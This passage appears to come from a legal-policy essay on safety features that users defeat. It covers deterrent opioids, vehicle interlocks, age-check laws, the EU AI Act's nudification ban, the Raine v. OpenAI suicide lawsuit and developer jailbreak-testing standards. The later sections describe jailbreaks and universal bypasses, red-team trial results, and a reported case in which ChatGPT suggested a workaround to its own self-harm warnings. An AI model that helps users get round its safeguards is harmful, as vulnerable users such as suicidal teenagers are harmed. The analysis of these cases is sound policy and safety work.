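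Abuse then shifted from snorting to injecting. This is the substitution the FDA warns about in its guidance, except that people kept using the same drug and changed how they took it.

The first sign of harm came within months, in August 2012, when Tennessee health officials sent out an alert about a serious blood disorder in people who had injected the new tablets. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* reports that the odds of having injected reformulated Opana ER were 35 times as high among people with the disorder as among those without it. The number of cases was small and the plausible range for this ratio runs from 3.9 to 312, but even 3.9 is a strong association.

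An HIV outbreak followed in a rural Indiana county that had usually reported fewer than five cases a year, according to *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015). By 21 April 2015 the state had diagnosed 135 people in the outbreak, most of them linked to others with whom they had shared syringes to inject oxymorphone. A later review, *Opioid Use Disorders in People Living with HIV/AIDS*, gives a total of 181.

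In March 2017 the FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the reformulated drug no longer outweighed its risks. In June the FDA (2017) asked Endo to withdraw the drug. This was the first time the agency had tried to remove an opioid from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo agreed to work with the agency on an orderly removal, according to ContagionLive's *Opana ER Pulled from Market Following FDA Request*.

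The infections don't prove that the new tablet alone caused the outbreak. Shared needles spread the virus, and some of these people might have injected the old tablet. But besides the outbreak, the FDA had national data on the shift to injecting, and the timing is consistent with the new tablet having contributed.

The people harmed were deliberately defeating a safety feature, and the FDA counted their injuries in full. Under the *Wheels* rule, a manufacturer could have tried to exclude them as gross abusers, and under New York's *Robinson* rule, defeating the feature might have been enough to end a claim about the design. When the standard is total harm, an infection counts the same whether the victim was careful or reckless, and whether the victim crushed the tablet or was later infected by someone who did.

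The FDA has since become more sceptical of deterrent products. It questioned whether even an effective abuse-deterrent stimulant would benefit public health, according to Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Abuse Deterrent Formulation Voted Beneficial By FDA Panel, But Questions Remain*. It also has to consider the rest of the market. The FDA warns that if a cheap generic is easier to crush than the branded tablet, people may seek out the generic, and the brand's protection then achieves little.

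### Alcohol interlocks and the months after removal

An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting until the driver has given a breath sample with little or no alcohol. American courts and licensing authorities mostly impose interlocks on people convicted of drink-driving, who have a motive to defeat them. The driver can get a sober friend to blow into the device, save a breath sample in a balloon, start the car without the device or borrow another car.

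NHTSA publishes model specifications for these devices, which states may adopt and which it last revised in full in 2013. The specifications include circumvention tests, in which a laboratory tries to pass the breath test with air that hasn't come straight from a person's lungs, such as a filtered sample, and checks that the device records any start made without a breath test. The device also requires further samples during the drive. This makes it harder to rely on a friend to pass the first test, because the friend would have to ride along to give the later samples.

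If the driver fails or ignores a test on the road, the interlock sounds an alarm and logs the violation for the authorities. It doesn't cut the engine, since that could cause a crash. Much of its strength therefore comes from recording defeats it can't prevent, so its effectiveness depends on how well officials review the log.

Despite these gaps, interlocks reduce reoffending while they are installed. A 2011 systematic review by Elder and colleagues found that drivers with an interlock were rearrested for drink-driving about two-thirds less often, at the median, than comparable offenders without one. The difference largely disappeared after the interlocks were removed, because they had prevented drink-driving without changing drivers' habits.

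Such comparisons may overstate the device's effect, because offenders who agree to an interlock may be more cooperative than those who refuse it, and many offenders never install the one they are required to have. Comparing whole states avoids this problem, since it includes everyone who refused, cheated or drove another car. Kaufman and Wiebe did so in 2016 and found about 15% fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes in states that required interlocks for all convicted drink-drivers. Those states may also police drink-driving harder, so the laws may not account for the whole difference. The smaller figure is still more useful to a legislator, because it measures deaths in the population instead of arrests among people who accepted the device.

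Reoffending after the device is removed is a different kind of failure from the heroin deaths, because the driver returns to roughly the earlier level of risk and the crashes prevented while the device was installed stay prevented. If the benefit lasts only while the device is installed, the natural remedy is to keep it in longer, perhaps until the driver has gone several months without a failed test.

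### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

For the 1974 model year, federal rules led carmakers to fit most new American cars with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, and owners disconnected the system or left the belt permanently fastened behind them.

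Leon Robertson, a researcher at IIHS, observed drivers on the road and reported in 1975 that about 59% of those in 1974 cars with the interlock wore a belt. In 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a warning light, about 28% did. So roughly 41% of drivers in the newer cars had got round the interlock, if only by unbuckling after starting the engine.

Whether the interlock succeeded depends on which drivers are counted. If 28 drivers in 100 would have buckled up anyway, the interlock was aimed at the other 72, of whom 31 buckled up and 41 did not. Most of the people it was aimed at defeated it, but it still doubled belt use among all drivers. Because belts prevent deaths, it very probably saved lives while it lasted, although the owners of the two model years may have differed in other ways, and more owners might have disconnected it with time.

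The interlock requirement lasted about a year. Congress banned it in October 1974, in the same act that required carmakers to repair safety defects for free. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Gerald Ford called the interlock "intensely unpopular" and "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". He also noted that more than 56,000 people had died on the roads the year before, and urged Americans to wear their belts.

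Ford objected to the government forcing adults to protect themselves. He did not dispute that the interlock worked, and counting deaths can't settle his objection. The objection applies less to an alcohol interlock or a driver monitor, which also protect people outside the car. But even someone who cares only about the number of deaths has to take drivers' anger seriously, because drivers who dislike a feature can disable it in their own cars or persuade legislators to remove it from every car, including those whose owners had got used to it.

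### Frequent defeats, useful features

These cases come out in a different order depending on whether one counts defeats or harm:

| Feature | Did people defeat it? | Effect on the behaviour it targeted | Effect on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 | Yes, about 4 drivers in 10 | Belt use roughly doubled | Probably fewer deaths, until Congress ended it |
| Alcohol interlock | Yes, or drove another car | Rearrests down by about two-thirds while installed | About 15% fewer alcohol-related crash deaths in states requiring it for all offenders |
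| Reformulated OxyContin | Sometimes, with effort | Misuse down by about 40% | No clear change in overdose deaths; more heroin deaths |
| Reformulated Opana ER | Yes, by injecting | Snorting gave way to injecting | HIV infections and a blood disorder |

OxyContin's new tablet was much harder to defeat than the seat-belt interlock but has produced less benefit, mainly because of what people did next. A driver who defeated the interlock faced the same risk as an unbelted driver in 1973, before the interlock. Someone who could no longer crush OxyContin could buy heroin, which was cheaper, stronger and of unknown purity. To predict a feature's net effect, a designer should therefore ask both whether the most determined users can defeat it and what they will do if they can't.

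For driver monitoring, the substitute can be much milder, since a driver who finds the camera too strict can switch the assistance off and steer. But a carmaker's figure for crashes per mile with the assistance on leaves out that driver, just as a count of poison-centre calls per prescription leaves out people who moved to heroin. To include everyone, the carmaker would have to compare all driving in cars that have the stricter monitor with all driving in similar cars that don't. It could do this fairly well by first releasing the stricter monitor as an update to a random half of its cars.

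### Slow answers and hidden victims

A regulator is right to care about a safety feature's net effect, but waiting to establish it can delay action for years. The FDA's advisers were still arguing about OxyContin ten years after the change, by which time deterrent opioids made up only 2% of American opioid prescriptions. Opana ER stayed on sale for almost five years after the Tennessee alert. A regulator can act sooner if it treats a cluster of severe injuries with a known cause as enough reason to intervene, without first calculating a national total that 181 infections in Indiana would barely change.

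Total deaths can also stay the same while harm shifts from some people to others. If the new OxyContin kept some teenagers from starting and led some people who were already addicted to switch to heroin, it prevented deaths in the first group and caused deaths in the second. The balance may also improve over time, because fewer beginners now means fewer addicted adults later. Alpert and colleagues raise this possibility, but their data end in 2013, too early to test it.

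It also matters who is responsible for the transferred harm. Purdue neither sold heroin nor controlled its price, and a court would hesitate to blame a company for deaths from a dealer's heroin after the company had made its own product safer. A government deciding whether to require such tablets does not have the same excuse, because it can pay for addiction treatment at the same time and so give people who stop using the drug a better alternative than heroin.

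Judging by averages can also favor the maker too much. Suppose a driver monitor prevents 100 deaths a year compared with having no monitor, and a slightly better one at the same price would prevent 130. The carmaker can truthfully say that its monitor saves lives, but 30 people still die each year whom the better one would have saved. Their families could show a jury a reasonable alternative design, whatever the fleet's average. A good overall result shows that the feature is better than nothing, but design-defect law usually requires more.

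## Online services and AI models: duties to take reasonable steps

Legislators expect some users to get around the rules they write for online services. A child can type a false date of birth, and no website can stop every child who tries. Several recent laws therefore require companies to take reasonable steps, so compliance depends on the measures a company takes. A platform can comply even if some children get in, and it can break the law by doing nothing even if no child has tried.

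### Australia's under-16 accounts

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. *eSafety's Implementation of the Social Media Age Restrictions* (2025), published by the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, sets out the duty. A platform that fails to take these steps risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, according to AdNews' *Social media given a 'how to' on keeping children out* (2025). The law does not penalise children who get accounts anyway, or their parents.

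The regulator's guidance on what counts as reasonable prescribes no method of checking age and no minimum accuracy, according to AEI's *Identifying Under 16s for Social Media Management the Australian Way*. Platforms have to find and close the accounts children already hold, stop them from opening new ones, and mitigate circumvention. A government-sponsored trial had found that neither asking users their age nor having a parent vouch for them was satisfactory on its own.

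The Australian Government's *Clear guidance for industry ahead of social media minimum age laws* makes platforms responsible for "proactively addressing attempts at circumvention" and expects them to adopt better technology as it appears. Bird & Bird's *"Reasonable Steps" under Part 4A of the Online Safety Act 2021 (Cth)* notes that they must also be able to demonstrate their efforts. If a child lies about their age, the platform can defend itself by showing that it took sensible steps to detect such lies, but not merely by proving that the child lied.

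Without an accuracy figure, deciding whether a platform did enough is much like looking for a reasonable alternative design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 children try to keep their accounts. An age check stops 80,000 of them, and software that looks for signs of a young user finds half of the rest within three months. That leaves 10,000. If the platform could find another 6,000 only by demanding identity documents from 400,000 adults who look young, a regulator might reasonably accept its decision not to. If it could find the same 6,000 by acting on user reports it had been ignoring, its failure to find them is evidence of a breach.

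In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. That figure measures effort, which suits a duty to take reasonable steps, but it is weak evidence of how many children stayed away. One child may have had accounts on five platforms, and some accounts were probably dormant. If a child lost an account and opened another with a false age, the figure would include the removal but not the new account. Only a survey of children could show how often that happened.

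### "Highly effective" age checks in Britain

The UK's Online Safety Act imposes something closer to a duty of result. A service that publishes pornography must use age checks to ensure that children are "not normally able" to encounter it, and the checks must be "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. The word "normally" allows for some children getting through.

*Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, lists methods that can qualify, including matching a face to an identity document and estimating age from a face. Self-declaration doesn't qualify, and neither does a debit card payment, because children can have debit cards. Any method must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. *The Safety Net* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bristows, explains that accuracy is about how a method performs in laboratory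 conditions, while robustness is about how it performs in unexpected or real-world conditions. Reliability means similar results from similar inputs. A check that works well on cooperative adults in a laboratory may therefore be accurate but not robust.

Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* asks a service to mitigate only those circumvention methods that are "easily accessible to children" and that children may reasonably be assumed to use. This combines two tests used elsewhere. Under the ISO standard for machine interlocks, the question is whether the means of defeat are readily available, and the *Wheels* court considered whether owners could be expected to defeat the feature. A method that needs a skilled forger meets neither of Ofcom's conditions, so a service does not have to mitigate it, but the service has to respond once an app does the forging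 for anyone who downloads it.

Children can avoid age checks by using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another country. Bristows says services should not enable or encourage this. A site can meet that modest demand and still let in every child who already has a VPN. Australia goes further in its guidance, expecting platforms to look for other signs that a user is in the country. According to Ofcom, the number of people using VPN apps each day in the UK roughly doubled to more than 1.4 million after most of the checks began in July 2025, and later fell back. Many of them were presumably adults who did not want to show identification to a pornography site, so the increase doesn't measure how many children avoided the checks.

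In March 2026 Ofcom and the UK's data protection regulator issued a joint statement on age checks. PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance for the Online Safety* criticized the statement for repeating the four criteria without explaining how to assess them. This vagueness leaves honest companies unsure whether they have done enough, but with a fixed pass mark, reluctant companies would know how little they could get away with.

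Enforcement has so far done little to settle what "robust" requires. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million because its age checks were not highly effective. Ofcom had earlier fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. National Law Review reports that Ofcom was lenient towards a provider that responded quickly to an investigation. The real test of the standard would be a good age check that children had learned to defeat, and none of these cases involved one.

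### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The wording on human behaviour is close to that for machinery, but the machinery wording doesn't mention interaction with other systems. Such interaction would include, for example, a program that keeps rewording a request until an AI model stops refusing it.

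The definition matters most for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants. Their providers will have to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Most chatbots and image generators are not high-risk in this sense, so the requirement does not cover the refusals people most often try to defeat.

A newer part of the Act does cover some of them. In late December 2025, X added image editing to its chatbot, Grok, and users made huge numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*). In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to ban AI systems that produce such images, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

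### A ban that depends on the provider's safeguards

The main prohibition, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. Read alone, this wording could outlaw any image generator that a persistent user can trick into producing such images.

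Recital 12 of the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, limits the ban for providers to two cases. In the first, the provider intends the system to make the prohibited material, so an app designed to undress people without their consent is banned even if it has refusals and filters. In the second, the system has another purpose, as an ordinary image generator does, but the prohibited result is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

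Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must allow for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". Rewording a request to get past a filter involves no modification, so the provider should have planned for it. Spending a week retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals probably does count as significant modification. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that a significantly modified model counts as a new system and that the person who modified it is responsible for it.

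The word "reproducible" also excludes some failures. AI models can respond differently to the same request, so a single bad image may be a fluke. But a method that works once in 50 attempts is reproducible in practice if the generator lets a user try 50 times in an evening.

A provider's duty continues after release. If someone observes or reports a circumvention, the provider should correct it as far as is reasonable given the system and how the provider released it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a circumvention method for all users, but a developer that has published its model for download can't change the copies people already have. The recital allows for this difference. That is fair for repairs, but it places the weakest duty of repair on the models that are hardest to repair. A regulator could compensate by expecting stronger safeguards before a developer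 releases such a model.

*Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written by the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch before the law was final, argued that a provider with appropriate security and corrective measures should not be liable for misuse by third parties or for a jailbreak (a method of getting a model past its refusals). Recital 12 gives providers most of that protection. A provider is not responsible for every jailbreak, but it may be responsible for an easy one, or for one it knew about and did not address.

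The ban also covers some users who defeat the safeguards. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional activity. Recital 12 applies the ban on use to a deployer who "circumvents the preventive measures" to make the prohibited material, but not to accidental results or lawful uses of a badly protected system. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would therefore probably be a matter for criminal law, which the ban leaves in place.

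The European Commission's position on circumvention is still provisional. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the Commission expects a provider that learns of misuse for a prohibited purpose to take appropriate measures (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act*, 2025). Draft guidelines for the new ban on AI "nudification" apps are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, 2026).

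How strictly regulators read "adequate" will matter to the largest companies. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of real people, and that users can get round the blocks. The existence of a workaround doesn't by itself put either company in breach. A regulator would still have to establish how much skill the workaround takes, how reliably it works, whether competitors' models resist it, and what the company did after someone reported it.

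Providers that violate the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). These sites are in the first category, so their safeguards don't matter, and the problem is finding and blocking the operators. The European Commission has started with intermediaries, asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. NHTSA took a similar approach when it acted against the seller of steering-wheel weights.

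### Raine v. OpenAI

Regulators can assess safeguards in general, but a court must decide a single user's case. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, which injured workers also used against the makers of machines with safety guards.

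OpenAI answered in November that the harm resulted from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). The company cited terms of use that prohibited use by teenagers without a parent's consent, use for suicide or self-harm, and bypassing ChatGPT's protective measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, its lawyers added that ChatGPT had directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

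Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). The family also accuses the company of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. Outsiders can't check the two accounts against the conversations because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal.

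"Unforeseeable" is the most important word in OpenAI's list. California's standard jury instruction on product misuse excuses the maker only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms of use are poor evidence that misuse was unforeseeable. A company that forbids users to bypass its protections has evidently considered that some will, just as GM's remark that "everybody knows" trucks are overloaded showed that GM expected overloading. The same reasoning applies to the clause about teenagers. The terms may help OpenAI on other points, such as whether it warned users.

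The 100 referrals are harder to assess because, like the driver's 23 lock-outs in *Benavides*, they are evidence for both sides. They suggest that the safety feature partly worked, and a jury may well give OpenAI credit for them, but they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected a user in danger and the conversations continued. The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and the family can cite them as a feasible alternative, as the victims' expert did with Tesla's one-week suspension.

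The extent of the circumvention is also unclear. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given Raine the idea for the workaround. If so, the safeguard was more like a machine guard that comes with instructions for removing it than one that a user saws off. OpenAI acknowledged in the same month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A user can have a long conversation without trying to defeat a safeguard, so any harm that arose this way would count as a failure in ordinary use. Separately, OpenAI says that Raine had a history of depression, and it could argue on causation that he might have died even without ChatGPT.

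Courts may not rule on these questions for some time. In July 2026, lawyers told a California judge that about two dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT led people to kill or otherwise harm themselves could grow to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The judge was still deciding how to organise the litigation, which could last for years.

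### What developers count as an adequate safeguard

Developers of AI models have set their own standards for the most dangerous kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but none of these developers promises that users will never get past a refusal.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* in February 2025. Under these principles, a developer first states which outcomes it wants to prevent and which attackers it has in mind, including their skills and resources. It then describes its safeguards, collects evidence that they stop those attackers, and plans how to keep checking after release. Finally, it must justify its conclusion that these steps are enough, preferably with outside review. A bypass by someone far more capable than the stated attackers doesn't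 refute the developer's claim, though it may show that the developer should have planned for stronger attackers.

Anthropic applied a standard of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time focused on people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Testing had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. The company mainly aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request within a forbidden subject, and said it was not trying to stop every narrow one. It also had to show that it could find and fix a bypass before the bypass added much to anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe.

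OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) likewise allows a developer to rely on more than refusals. Monitoring can be adequate even when a model helps a malicious user, as long as it catches the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The developer can also base access on trust, giving a vetted laboratory answers that it withholds from an anonymous account.

These standards resemble the attack-potential scores for IT products, but they also include how many different requests one method unlocks and how fast the developer can repair the damage. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) shows how such measurements could be combined. Testers measure how much effort a bypass takes. The developer then estimates the remaining harm by modeling how many would-be attackers would give up at that level of effort. When somebody finds an easier bypass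 after release, the estimate rises, and the developer has to act before it passes an agreed limit. The estimate depends on guesses about how many attackers there are and how persistent they are, and nobody has much data on either.

The evidence is better on how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. In a trial that Anthropic reported in January 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a model guarded by separate filters for requests and answers, and none found a universal jailbreak. But that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a lighter version, which in its tests increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. In a public trial in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

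AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) stated that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. It also reported that, for biological misuse, experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one model and more than 7 hours in another released six months later.

### Does one bypass prove failure?

Those results support opposite conclusions, depending on the standard for failure. If a safeguard fails as soon as someone gets past it, the safeguards on every model AISI tested failed. If it fails only when it leaves serious harm as easy to cause as before, the later model did about 40 times better than the earlier one, at least against experts.

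The argument for the strict view is that a jailbreak can be copied, so only the first person has to spend the seven hours. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 40 hours to find, its discoverer posts it, and 1,000 people use it before the developer blocks it. The average effort is 2.4 minutes per person, and everyone after the first spends only the time needed to copy some text. The same problem arose in scoring the device that fools a cabin camera.

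The copying argument is right about what to measure, but not every bypass is equally serious. If the developer notices within hours and only ten people have used the jailbreak, the average is four hours per person, and the other 990 have to start again. Many people who find a jailbreak also keep it to themselves or report it for a reward. A strict standard that no developer can meet gives no reason to prefer the model that takes seven hours to jailbreak over the one that takes ten minutes.

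How to judge a safeguard depends largely on how many times someone must get past it to cause harm. A person making a fake nude of a colleague needs to do so only once, and blocking the method hours later doesn't help the victim. Building a biological weapon would take a long series of correct answers, probably over weeks, as well as practical work. Each refusal delays the attacker and gives the developer another chance to notice. It is therefore reasonable to judge safeguards against weapons by the delay and detection they provide, while safeguards against fake intimate images have to stop most attempts on the first try. In Raine's case, the harm developed over months, so the company had many chances to intervene, and how it used them matters more than whether any single refusal worked.

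The milder test, whether serious harm became harder, lets the developer choose which harms count as serious. A company with excellent protection against weapons and poor protection for lonely teenagers can report only the first. The test also doesn't show where blocked users went. Someone refused by a hosted model can download an open one and remove its safeguards, much as some people who could no longer crush OxyContin moved to heroin. When people can already cause a harm with open models, a stronger refusal in a hosted model protects the company's reputation more than the public.

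### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Online services and AI models face the same basic problem as driver monitoring. A filter that checks the wording of a request can meet its specification and still miss the meaning, just as a torque sensor can correctly measure a weight hung on the steering wheel and miss that the driver's hands are off it. Once a trick is known, its further use is foreseeable. Stricter checks annoy people who had no bad intentions. The victim is often a bystander with little control over the software, such as a woman in a faked image or a pedestrian hit by a stranger's Tesla.

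The first problem with the comparison to cars is distribution. Someone has to make, ship and sell a doll's head, which limits how many drivers use one and leaves a seller for the regulator to pursue. A jailbreak is usually a piece of text that can reach thousands of people in an afternoon for free, and it may have no seller. A practice rare enough for a carmaker to disregard is likely to still be rare six months later, but an AI developer can't assume that a rare jailbreak will stay rare for even a week.

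Online services can also be repaired faster, which is a reason to demand more of the companies that run them. A carmaker can send an update to two million cars, but it first has to test that they still drive safely. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can add a filter the same day, and can suspend a single account. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker locked out of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account when it learned of the situation. Reed-Prentice could not have switched off one of its moulding machines remotely. The argument in *Robinson* that a maker can't follow its product after the sale is therefore very weak when a company handles every request on its own computers, but it still applies to a developer whose model anyone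 can download. The EU's Product Liability Directive makes a similar distinction, based on whether the product was still within the maker's control.

Companies could use that control too freely. Detecting misuse means reading conversations, or having software read them, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell a carmaker. Under Recital 12, providers are expected to follow up misuse within the limits of privacy law. A duty to take reasonable steps has to account for the loss of privacy as well as the harm from false refusals.

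The largest difference is in the users. The law of defeated guards developed around adults who knew what the guard was for, and *Robinson* refers to "consciously bypassing" safety features. That phrase fits a licensed driver who uses a steering-wheel weight, but it is a poor description of a 13-year-old who enters a false birthday, and a worse one of someone in despair who keeps rephrasing a question. In the last two cases, the person getting round the feature is the person it exists to protect. Nobody would say that a four-year-old who opens a medicine bottle has misused it, because the cap is meant to keep that child out. The comparison isn't exact, since a teenager is more capable and may understand the rules. But a company that offers a chatbot to the public and knows that some users are suicidal should treat their attempts to get past its refusals as part of the danger it has to design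 for. Blaming them makes sense only if the company was entitled to expect better judgement from them.
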